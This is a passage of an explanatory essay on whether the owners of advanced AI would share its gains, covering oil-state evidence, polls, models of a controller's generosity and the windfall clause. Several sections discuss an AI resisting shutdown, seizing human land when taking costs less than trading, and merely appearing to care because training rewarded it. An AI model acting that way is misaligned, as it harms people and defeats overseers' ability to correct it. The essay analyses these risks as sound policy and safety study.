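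Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the idea to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because they get a return. A state that taxes wages earns more if its workers are healthy and educated, so it pays for schools and hospitals. If AI produced most of the income, that return would disappear. Drago and Laine reply to the objection that parents will always want human teachers by noting that somebody still has to pay for the school.

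They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, for two reasons. Oil runs out, so even the worst-run oil state has some reason to prepare its people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. And an oil state still needs people in its army and ministries. They suggest watching where governments get their money as an early sign of trouble. Taxes on company profits made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

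The comparison with oil states is imperfect because most of those governments own their oil, while private companies own the leading AI systems. A government would have to tax those companies heavily or take them over before it could fund itself from AI. It might be too weak to do either, in which case the danger would be that a company could ignore the state.

### What happened in countries with oil?

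The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports scored lower on a standard scale of democracy five years later, after allowing for income, religion and how democratic they had been before. He also found tentative support for several explanations, including low taxes, generous spending and bigger budgets for the security forces.

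In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. They instead followed 168 countries over time, in some cases as far back as 1800, and compared resource-rich countries with neighbours that had few resources. Countries didn't become less democratic as their resource income rose, and in some tests they became slightly more democratic.

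Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil's political effect had changed during the period Haber and Menaldo studied. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments took over the industry and began to receive the money. When Andersen and Ross tested Haber and Menaldo's data for a change at that point, they found that oil had since made it harder for dictatorships to become democracies.

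I find this the most useful result for thinking about AI because it suggests that the harm came from rulers getting the money, not from the oil itself. It also means that taxing AI companies to share their profits could make a government more like a rentier state. However, the evidence that oil keeps dictators in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies, and most of the governments that might soon tax large AI companies are democracies.

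Even dictatorships with similar oil wealth can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly over $8,000 per person each year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, child deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

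Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which led Oman's ruler to buy support with public services. That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well, but rulers would lose this reason to provide services if AI made revolt hopeless. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who shares out of fear can go back to repression later. They think a country would probably have to be a democracy already to escape the intelligence curse.

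Norway is Drago and Laine's main example of a country that escaped the oil curse. Its sovereign wealth fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when they wrote, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. The country had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service long before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already quite democratic did not.

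Norway shows that a democracy can receive a huge unearned income and share it for decades. But the country still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources, and it needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, army and oil platforms. No country has yet tested whether a democracy would last if it needed hardly any of its citizens' labour.

### Could people lose influence without anyone taking it?

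Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their governments even without the malicious actor or selfish elite that most of these models include. A ministry might use AI to write regulations because AI is faster, an army might buy autonomous weapons because its rivals have them, and politicians might ask AI what a law means because the law has become too complicated to read. Each decision may be sensible, but together they replace the people whose cooperation the state used to need.

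Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, people are well off and still vote, crime is low and public services are excellent, but elections have little influence on what the government does. In the more severe one, the state treats its citizens as a nuisance or a threat, and they struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

They also think that attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another part worse. If people lose their wages and the government supports them with money from AI companies, they come to depend on the government for their income. The government depends less on them, because they no longer fund it. A government that can stop everybody's income has a powerful way to discourage opposition.

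This is a serious objection to relying on state payments alone, but it relies heavily on the assumption that people don't react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. People who still have some power might interrupt that progress. But they might be slow to act if the early stages bring good services and higher incomes, as the milder scenario suggests.

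### Don't democracies already support people they don't need?

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) say the pessimistic view may be "too fatalistic". Nearly every rich country already makes large payments to people whose labour it doesn't much need, such as destitute, disabled or old people. Public pensions alone cost rich countries around 8% of their output on average. Governments have kept paying them, although retired people pay less tax than workers and rarely riot.

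But workers may support pensions because they expect to grow old themselves. If that is the main reason, today's generosity is weak evidence that someone who owns a thousand robots, and never expects to need the money, would support payments to others.

Payments to people disabled from birth are a better test, because no working voter can join that group. Rich countries do support them, which suggests that self-interest isn't the whole explanation, though a voter might have a disabled child or grandchild. But concern for others seems limited when the recipients can't vote. Rich donor countries gave about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024.

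Full automation would also reverse the politics of welfare. Today a working majority decides how much to give to people who don't work. If hardly anyone worked, most voters would receive the payments and could vote for them out of self-interest, without relying on the owners' sympathy. They would still need some way to make the owners pay.

As Trammell and Ho describe it, if one rich person cheats on her taxes today, the others in effect act together against her, because their taxes fund the courts that pursue her. They keep paying because the same thing would happen to them if they stopped. The arrangement doesn't require the recipients to be productive, so it could in principle last forever.

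Tax revenue seems more fragile if only a few people pay. If there are 1,000 equal taxpayers and one refuses, the state loses a tenth of 1% of its budget, and the other 999 can easily pay for enforcing the law. If there are three and one refuses, it loses a third, and if that person persuades another to join, it keeps only a third of its revenue. Breaking up the largest holdings of AI could therefore make taxes more secure, even if total wealth stayed the same.

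Trammell and Ho also mention a much more forceful safeguard, in which citizens own machines that they can shut down with a switch. This would restore something like the power to strike. They offer it mainly as an extreme example, and note how dangerous it would be to add such switches carelessly to essential equipment.

Another reason for hope is that institutions often outlast the conditions that created them. Mass armies helped win the vote for many working men, for example, but the United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking the vote away from anyone. By then, people expected to vote, and any politician who proposed taking that right away would have lost.

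Harmful institutions can last too. Acemoglu's example is the American South after the Civil War, where former slaves gained freedom and formal voting rights, but the old elite kept them in badly paid farm work and eventually stopped most of them from voting. The elite could do this because it still had land, money and armed supporters. An institution is more likely to survive if the people it protects have some power of their own. The end of conscription is a limited test because the government still needed its citizens' taxes and work.

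### What are voters asking for now?

People still have that power today, and in the United States many of them want a share of the gains. The best-documented poll, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June about a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69% among the half who read that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64% among the half who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders.

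That five-point gap could be chance, since each half had only about 845 people. The results by party are more revealing. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 59% of Republicans supported the plan when the question didn't name Sanders, and 48% when it did. The results show no undecided option, so some of this support may come from people who had never thought about the subject.

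Support for sharing AI wealth appears to be lower when people choose from a list of policies than when they are asked about it directly. Two weeks earlier, Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 people to tick every policy they wanted from a list. About 40% chose a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay a dividend to every American. It was the most popular item, just ahead of free retraining at 37%.

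JUST Capital, a non-profit that surveys Americans about how companies behave, found in 2026 that 65% thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies create. Support was 75% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans. In nearly every group, people's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits.

The largest survey, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), measured opinion on 79 policies after people had read short arguments for and against each. Supporters outnumbered opponents on 61 of them. Policies on jobs and training were clearly more popular than taxes or public ownership, which CSAIP describes as less familiar. CSAIP wants the gains from AI to reach everyone, so it had no obvious reason to play down support for public ownership.

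If AI replaced most workers, the policies voters prefer might be the wrong ones. Retraining helps someone who can move to a new job, but not if machines can do that job too. Voters could change their minds once this became clear, but by then they might have less power to get the policies they wanted.

Some of the pressure has already reached the companies. Sanders announced a bill on 2 June 2026 that would make the largest AI companies hand over half of their shares. According to Cappelletti and Kim (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, approached Sanders privately, and the two met soon after the announcement. But Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had been suggesting a government stake to officials well before the bill. He may have wanted to head off public anger, as Earl Grey did, or to give the government a reason to protect his company.

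Opponents of data centres have had more direct success, stopping at least 20 American projects in early 2026. Local opposition works because AI companies need land and electricity, and because opponents don't need federal officials to agree with them.

However, these opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and aren't demanding a share of the gains. A town could demand money before allowing construction, but that money would go to the town, and a company that found the price too high could build elsewhere. To win a share for everyone, voters would have to combine local refusals into a national demand, such as a public stake in exchange for permission to build.

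Governments would make the owners of AI share the gains if elections still decided who governed and the results remained very hard to ignore. They are hard to ignore now largely because soldiers, officials and judges can refuse to cooperate. To keep it that way, either enough of these people would have to keep their jobs, or the public would need real control over the AI that replaced them. The public would have to secure that control while governments and companies still needed its cooperation.

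## Would a controller under no pressure choose to share?

Suppose the public fails to secure that control in time. One person, company or ruling group decides what the most capable AI does, and no customer, worker, voter or rebel can make the controller worse off for keeping the gains. Everyone else then gets only what the controller chooses to give them. The hopeful argument is that the controller wouldn't have to be especially kind, because someone rich enough would give away a great deal even if they cared only slightly about others.

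### How cheap would generosity be?

A controller that gave away 1% of a $10 trillion annual income would provide about $12 for each person alive, while 1% of a $10 quadrillion income would provide about $12,000 each. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) make a similar calculation for the whole world economy. If output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, which takes about six doublings, 5% of it would pay everyone $40,000 a year. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. In an extremely rich world, they argue, it might not matter much whether the richest state gave 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gave something.

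Whether the controller would give even that much depends on how its wants grow with its income. Economists describe wants with a utility function, a formula relating satisfaction to spending. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction, so going from $1 trillion to $2 trillion adds only as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. With linear utility, every extra dollar adds the same satisfaction.

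Let *c* be what the controller spends on its own aims, *g* what it gives away, and *a* how much it cares about the gift. If both wants are logarithmic, its satisfaction is

ln *c* + *a* × ln *g*

At the best split, moving one more dollar from *c* to *g* makes no difference to the controller's satisfaction, so 1/*c* equals *a*/*g*, and the gift is *a* times what the controller spends on itself. If *a* is 0.01, it gives away about 1% at any income. Giving up that 1% reduces the satisfaction it gets from its own spending by the same amount at any income, but the gift does far more good when the controller is extremely rich.

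Other combinations give very different results. The controller in the table's second row spends $1 trillion on itself before it prefers giving, and the one in the third row cares enough to give $100 billion.

| Controller's own aims | Its concern for others | Gift per person from $10 trillion | Gift per person from $10 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | $12 | $12,000 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | $1,100 | $1.2 million |
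| Linear | Logarithmic | $12 | $12 |
| Linear | Linear, but weaker | Nothing | Nothing |

The cheap generosity argument describes the top half of the table. In the bottom half, the controller becomes a thousand times richer and nobody else receives any more money.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, states the general rule that as people get richer, their spending shifts to whichever want fades most slowly as they satisfy it. They point out that this want could easily be selfish. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to keep adding galaxies to a collection.

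The desire for status may never fade, since a person who wants the biggest monument has to keep outspending whoever has the second biggest. The desire for power over other people is worse for sharing, because a gift can reduce that power by giving people savings that let them say no. A controller who enjoys being obeyed might still hand out allowances, but would have a reason to make them easy to stop.

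A company in a race may put off giving until it has won, and high returns could keep it waiting even after that. If AI doubles the controller's wealth every year, a dollar it kept would grow to $1,024 in ten years, and a year later the same reason to wait would still apply. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some hope in this, because altruists may save more than selfish people and so end up with more of the world's wealth. But that would do little for people who need the money in the meantime.

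The treatment of farm animals partly tests whether people are generous when generosity requires little sacrifice. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people who like meat and only slightly about animals. Once society is rich enough, this planner discourages factory farming. So far, growth has had the opposite effect. Forethought notes that factory farming didn't exist in 1900 and that by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Demand for meat rose with income, while concern for the animals stayed too weak to compete with it. People presumably care more about each other than about chickens, but anyone who depends on a controller under no pressure would, like a chicken, have nothing to offer and no way to protest.

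### What people give when they don't have to

Billionaires have far more than they can comfortably spend. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate their combined wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income, and find little sign that richer people give a larger share.

The best-known promise to give more is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or when they die. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Institute for Policy Studies, 2025) followed the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year. Only one living couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given away half. Of the 22 American signers from any year who had died, eight had kept the promise.

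Most of the others are still alive, so they can't yet be said to have broken the pledge. It is more worrying that their fortunes have grown faster than they have given them away. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires had become 166% richer since 2010, after inflation. The Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, estimates that they would have to give another $367 billion to reach half. That implies they had given away roughly a sixth. If AI made fortunes grow several times faster, a donor with the same good intentions and habits would fall even further behind.

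About 80% of what the Giving Pledge's original signers gave went to private foundations, which can hold the money for years. Signing also doesn't reliably predict how much any one person will give. According to Fortune (2026), George Soros never signed and has given away 76% of his wealth, while Warren Buffett, who did sign, has given away 30%, though he has given more in dollars.

These figures are only weak evidence of what a controller of advanced AI would do. Today's donors get praise, influence and, in the United States, tax savings of up to 74 cents per dollar, so some of their giving responds to pressures that the controller would not face. But none of them has ever been able to end world poverty with 1% of a year's income, and some might do it if they could.

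Laboratory experiments remove more of the pressure. In a dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much, if any, to give to a stranger, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average, the dictators gave about 28% of the money, and 36% of dictators gave nothing.

Small changes to the game alter the result. A later reanalysis of Engel's data, summarised in FORRT's *Dictator games*, found that results differ significantly when dictators can also take money from the stranger. In the 39 experiments covered by Flage's *Taking games* (2025), where dictators take from the stranger instead of giving, dictators left the stranger 35.5% of the money, compared with 27.5% in the usual version. So people seem more generous when the money starts out as somebody else's, even if the final choice is the same.

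No experiment resembles control of the world's most valuable technology. The sums are usually small, the players know that a researcher will see the results, and they haven't spent years competing for the chance to be dictator. The 28% average is therefore useless as a forecast. The 36% is a better guide to the problem, because with a single controller the outcome depends on one person's choice rather than the average.

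Bostrom and colleagues suggest two routes to epsilon-magnanimity. Many people with different values could each hold some power, or the one person who holds it all must be at least slightly generous. On the first route, if ten controllers each had an independent 36% chance of keeping everything, the chance that all ten would do so is about 1 in 27,000. This calculation overstates the case for the first route, though, because the heads of AI companies have similar careers and friends and might well make similar choices.

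### Giving because other owners expect it

Several controllers could also pressure each other. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium", in which robot owners want to keep cooperating and each expects the others to give something to the rest of the population every year.

For example, ten owners might each gain 100 coins a year from dealing with the others and each give 10 coins to the public. If the others refuse to deal with any owner who stops giving, stopping would save her 10 coins and lose her 100, so she keeps giving even if she doesn't care about the public.

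Trammell and Ho call this arrangement a matter of luck and know of nobody who proposes relying on it. The same threat could equally make the owners pay for temples, or for nothing. A shock could also upset the arrangement, for example if one owner died and her son refused to give. The others would have to give up profitable dealings with him to punish him, and if they didn't, each would wonder why she was still paying.

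The owners could also renegotiate. If all ten agree to stop giving, each saves 10 coins and loses nothing, and the public has no say. Self-improving AI could weaken the arrangement further, because the technology that frees an owner from needing workers and customers could also free her from needing the other owners. If her machines can make nearly everything she used to buy from the other nine, she might gain only 5 coins a year from dealing with them. She would then rather be shut out than give 10.

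A shared norm might make the arrangement more stable, because the owners would at least know what to expect of each other. Nick Bostrom proposed one in *Superintelligence* (2014). His common good principle holds that people should develop superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted people to adopt it early so that it had time to become established. If the dictator-game results apply here at all, a future controller might be more willing to share after growing used to thinking of the wealth as everyone's.

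Bostrom and colleagues give two reasons why people might accept such a norm. One is fairness, since a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears some of the risk that it goes catastrophically wrong, and so should get some of the benefit if it goes well. The other is that nobody yet knows who will win. Most people would rather be sure of running their own life than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none, so they would gain from agreeing in advance to share both wealth and power.

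The second reason no longer applies to the winner once she has won. It is also weaker for people who like the gamble, who may be more likely to enter the race. Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* connects the common good principle to the windfall clause, which would not depend on the winner still wanting to share.

### Would powerful people come to agree, or make a deal?

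A controller with superintelligent advisers could think about ethics for longer, and with fewer mistakes, than any philosopher has. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't believe that powerful people would then converge on the right moral view and act on it. Some people do, including a surprising number of the pair's early readers, and they think even a dictator might turn out well.

Part of their argument is about why people agree today. People with very different beliefs all favour health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for, and may disagree. People also have practical reasons to hold socially acceptable opinions. The Mormon Church had endorsed polygamy for decades when its president, under heavy pressure from the American government, received a revelation in 1890 that it should stop. Most Mormons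 now disapprove of polygamy. A controller whom nobody can pressure will not have this kind of reason to change its views.

Advisers may not change this. A politician usually picks advisers who share her outlook and asks them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if there is a true morality, it may seem so strange or demanding that most people would prefer not to follow it. If there isn't one, people have no particular reason to end up with the same view.

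However, they set a very high bar by asking whether the future would be close to the best one possible, and even two very good people could disagree about that. For the gains to be shared, the controllers would only have to agree that other people should live well and be willing to pay for it, which is the harder part. Disagreement about the ideal future is fairly weak evidence that they wouldn't do so.

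MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people with different values. In their example, most people want an ordinary kind of utopia and a small group wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group could take all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* makes an earlier case for such bargains, including one between deep ecologists and people who care about animal welfare.

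Someone who owns nothing can't make these bargains, but a powerful person who cares about them could bargain for them. Suppose one controller wants to cover the deserts with telescopes and another wants everyone to have a home. The second could trade her deserts for building land, and millions of people with nothing to trade would get homes. This works best when the controllers want different things and at least one of those wants can be fully satisfied. If both want as much of everything as possible, each extra home means one fewer telescope.

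MacAskill and Moorhouse name two things that could ruin such bargains. The first is that if very few people hold power, none of them may care about everyone else. The second is that caring about others makes a person vulnerable to threats. A ruthless controller could threaten to starve a city unless the controller who wants everyone housed hands over her land. Whether or not she gives in, the world is worse than if the threat had never been made. They say they haven't studied threats in depth, and there is little public research on them.

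### Would an AI acting for itself find people worth trading with?

So far the controller has been human, and most humans have at least some feeling for others. An AI system that follows nobody's instructions and keeps its own earnings might have no such feeling. People who aren't worried about this often say that the solar system is enormous, so such a system could easily leave the Earth alone.

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that the Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it, because being able to afford it doesn't make him want to. In the terms of the earlier table, a system with linear aims and no concern for people gives nothing at any level of income.

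People might still have something to sell. The usual argument is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do 100 units of research or repair ten roofs, and a person can do a tenth of a unit of research or repair one roof. The machine gives up 10 units of research for each roof it repairs, while the person gives up only a tenth of a unit. If the person repairs a roof in exchange for 5 units of research, both are better off.

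The principle is correct, but it doesn't determine how much the person earns. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* makes this point while defending the idea in general. As in Restrepo's model, her pay can't exceed the cost of the machine time her work saves, here a tenth of an hour per roof. If machine time costs $50 an hour, she can earn up to $5 for an hour's work. If it falls to $1 an hour, she can earn at most ten cents, which is too little to feed her, even though trade would still benefit both sides.

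Econlib cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 between 2022 and 2024, though it expects physical limits to slow such falls. The optimists' best reply is that machine time might become more valuable instead. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that AI labour could become so valuable that AI systems would leave less valuable tasks to people. If machine time were worth $5,000 an hour, a person could earn up to $500 for the roof. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, also rejects the idea that people would become as obsolete as horses.

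But investors would respond to a price that high by building more machines. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett expects land and energy to be the lasting limits, and people need both to eat. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to live, and a 2 in 3 chance that they will within 100.

*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* concedes that comparative advantage guarantees people work, but not wages high enough to feed them. Its case for high wages rests partly on people owning the AI and spending their profits on things other people make. That is a reasonable hope if humans control the AI, but not if the AI keeps its own earnings. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* adds that people still keep some horses for pleasure, but far fewer than they did before cars.

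### When would taking be cheaper than trading?

Even low pay depends on the system choosing to trade with people. Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that the textbook argument for trade assumes both parties will continue to exist. Europeans who reached the Americas could have gained by trading with the people who lived there, but they often gained more by taking those people's land.

Suppose people occupy land that would be worth 100 coins a year to the system, and trade with them brings it 5 coins a year. Over 20 years, taking the land would bring 2,000 coins and trade would bring 100. If taking it costs less than 1,900 coins in fighting and damage, a system that cares only about coins will take it. The principle of comparative advantage holds throughout the example, but it doesn't prevent this. Only the cost of attacking people protects them, and that cost would presumably fall as the system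 became more capable.

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, accept that conflict is the likely result under present law, which treats an AI system as its owner's property. An owner whose system shares 40% of her goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and the system can't pursue its goals if she switches it off. In their model, each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

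Giving the AI a right not to be switched off can work with these numbers. If people exploit the AI but let it keep 1,500 points, it does better than by fighting, and people keep 3,500, which is more than they would get by leaving it alone. But if a surprise attack is worth only 3,999 points, no such deal exists, because giving the AI the 1,000 it could get by fighting leaves people with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI also has little reason to believe that people will honour a right that only leaves them worse off.

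Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. Courts could not enforce a treaty against destroying humanity, because nobody would be left to bring the case, but they could enforce billions of small bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer drug. Each bargain makes both sides better off, and an attack would end all future bargains. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it.

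Their numbers can be extended to estimate how much trade this requires. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 2,000 points more than peace. If a gain next year is worth 95% of the same gain today, trade worth 100 points a year, starting now, is also worth 2,000 points in total. If trade is worth more than 100 points a year, peace is worth more than a surprise attack. Peace still isn't automatic, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Each side has to trust the other to see that trade is worth more.

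The argument's weak point is its assumption that trade with people brings the AI 100 points a year. If human work could be replaced so cheaply that trade brought only 10 points a year, future bargains would be worth 200 points, and the AI would no longer have a reason to keep the peace. The prize from an attack might also have grown by then. Salib and Goldstein think people could keep something worth selling for longer than many expect, but their proposal gets weaker as human work loses value, which is when people most need it.

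A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Part of the answer was "cost disease", the effect that gave the waiters most of the bill in the restaurant with robot cooks. It helps people only as long as machines can't do the waiters' work too. Another doubt is whether companies could make money from AI systems with rights, which AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) discusses. A company that had spent billions on a system would be reluctant to let it keep its wages.

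Supporters of AI rights also expect these rights to speed up economic growth. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* compares the possible change in living standards by 2100 to the change between 1800 and 1975. But if AI systems own most of what they produce, people would share in that growth mainly through assets they had already bought, or through a state still able to tax the AI systems. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* describes a "peaceful disempowerment", in which humanity's share of wealth and power shrinks without violence.

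### What would the system have to want?

A powerful AI that chose to keep people alive would need very little energy to do so. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The form of a system's concern for people matters as much as its strength. If that concern and the system's other aims are both linear, and the concern is weaker, the system would put everything into its other aims. If the concern is logarithmic instead, the system would set aside a fixed amount for people, which could be enough because their basic needs don't grow with the system's income. The system would also have to care about people living as they choose, not just about how many are alive.

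Yudkowsky doubts that AI systems will be content with a modest share of resources. Companies train them on harder and harder problems, which rewards persistence, and a company that got an easygoing system would replace it with a more profitable one. Even a lazy system might build an energetic one to do its work. This argument is about what happens by default, so it doesn't rule out a system that is ambitious and also cares about people. But he thinks nobody yet knows how to create that concern reliably.

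Self-improvement makes this harder still, because an AI's concern for people has to survive every redesign. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing that concern on intact, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting through 100 generations. The real odds could be much better if the system cared about people, since it would then have a reason to check its successors carefully. It would lack that reason if it had only learned to appear to care because its training rewarded it for doing so.

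A controller under no pressure would share if it wanted other people to live well for their own sake, strongly enough to pay for what they need, and kept wanting this as it grew richer. An AI controller would also have to keep wanting this as it redesigned itself. Nobody could correct the controller later, so people would have to judge its character, or shape its goals if it were an AI, while they could still refuse it power.

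## Which promises made in advance could bind a company?

People would depend less on a controller's character if the controller had promised before winning to share the gains and couldn't take the promise back. A company also has more reason to make this promise before it knows whether it will win than after it has won.

### Why promise before anyone has won?

Suppose two equally good AI companies are racing, and the owner of each has an even chance of ending up with 100 coins or with 1. The owners could agree that the winner will pay the loser enough to leave each with 50.5 coins. If they have logarithmic utility, the gamble's expected utility is the average of ln 100 and ln 1, which is ln 10, so they value it the same as 10 certain coins and would much rather share. If their utility is linear, they value the gamble at 50.5 coins. Sharing then gains them nothing, and they would refuse if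 the agreement cost even one coin to arrange.

An owner who mainly wants a comfortable life is closer to the logarithmic case, and one who wants to shape the future is closer to the linear case. Overconfidence could also prevent a bargain that would have made both owners better off. An owner with logarithmic utility who thinks she has a 90% chance of winning values the gamble at 63 coins (100 to the power of 0.9). If both owners are that confident, they would together want at least 126 coins to settle, more than the 101 that exist.

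This bargain leaves out everyone who doesn't own an AI company. The public can't offer an owner part of a rival's winnings, but *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests several other incentives. Customers may prefer a company that shares. Skilled staff may work there for less, and one study it cites found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Governments may be slower to tax or seize a company that has already promised to give money away.

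A promise to share future earnings costs a company least when success looks unlikely. If a company has a 1% chance of earning 100 coins and promises half of them to the public, the promise costs it half a coin on average. Goodwill worth one coin today would make signing worthwhile. Once the chance of success has risen to 50%, the same promise costs 25 coins on average. For the leading AI companies, the period when such promises are cheap may be ending.

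A company may also hope to avoid a harsher law. Anthropic announced a fund of 5% of its shares less than five months after Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half the shares of the largest AI companies. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that the company was preparing for a record share sale while public reactions to AI were becoming more negative. This timing doesn't prove why Anthropic created the fund. But if a gift of 5% did stop a law that would have taken 50%, the public would gain only if the law had less than a one-in-ten chance of passing.

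All these reasons for promising are outside pressures that may have gone by the time the company has to pay, so the details of the promise matter a great deal. Five questions help to judge them:

- What triggers it?
- Who can change it?
- Who can enforce it?
- Who benefits?
- Does it hand over money or control?

### A clause for profits that no company has ever made

According to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, Nick Bostrom first proposed that AI companies should promise to give away part of any extreme profits. O'Keefe and colleagues turned the idea into the first full design, with some funding from OpenAI. Their trigger is a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of that year's world output, so it stays sensible if AI makes the whole economy much larger. They treat 1% of world output as a windfall, and found no company that had ever earned that much.

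The rates rise in steps, like income tax rates. O'Keefe and colleagues offer them as an illustration, not a final proposal. They apply them to a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.41 trillion | $24 billion |
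| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

The company would pay $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. That is about $60 for each person now alive, which would help poor people but wouldn't replace anyone's wages. If the company earned half of the world's output, it would owe about $58 trillion, or 44% of its profit, and each person's share would be roughly $7,100. The clause would therefore do most in the extreme case where a single company receives much of the world's income.

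The 1% bracket raises little money, but it has a legal purpose. A company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound by the clause. The payments also give practice to the distributor, the independent body that would receive the money and spend it for humanity's benefit. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to reach this bracket. Apple's profit, about 0.06% of world output, was too low.

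O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors can legally promise to give away half of their corporation's profits, even though they have to act in its interests. The promise is cheap when directors make it, because a windfall is unlikely, and it brings the company goodwill straight away. The distributor is the other party to the contract, so it could sue a company that refused to pay.

This defence conflicts with their argument that signing would send a "costly signal" that a company means to develop AI ethically, and so answer critics who call such gestures "ethics washing". A cheaper promise sends a weaker signal. As windfall profits become more likely, signing would give the public better evidence of a company's intentions, but its directors would find the promise harder to defend to shareholders.

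A company might try to avoid paying by moving its profits to another company that hasn't signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would make the clause cover every affiliate and count the whole group's profits. Like any gift of cash, the payments would also put a company behind rivals that reinvest everything. The gradual rates reduce this disadvantage but don't remove it. A company could also agree to sign only if its main rivals did.

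O'Keefe and colleagues support public solutions such as taxes as well as the windfall clause, but they point out that a tax mainly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, while the clause could pay for help anywhere. They also think the best charities do more good per dollar than governments do. Unlike a tax, though, a windfall clause needs the company's consent, and no leading AI company appears to have signed one.

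### What if the company never reports a profit?

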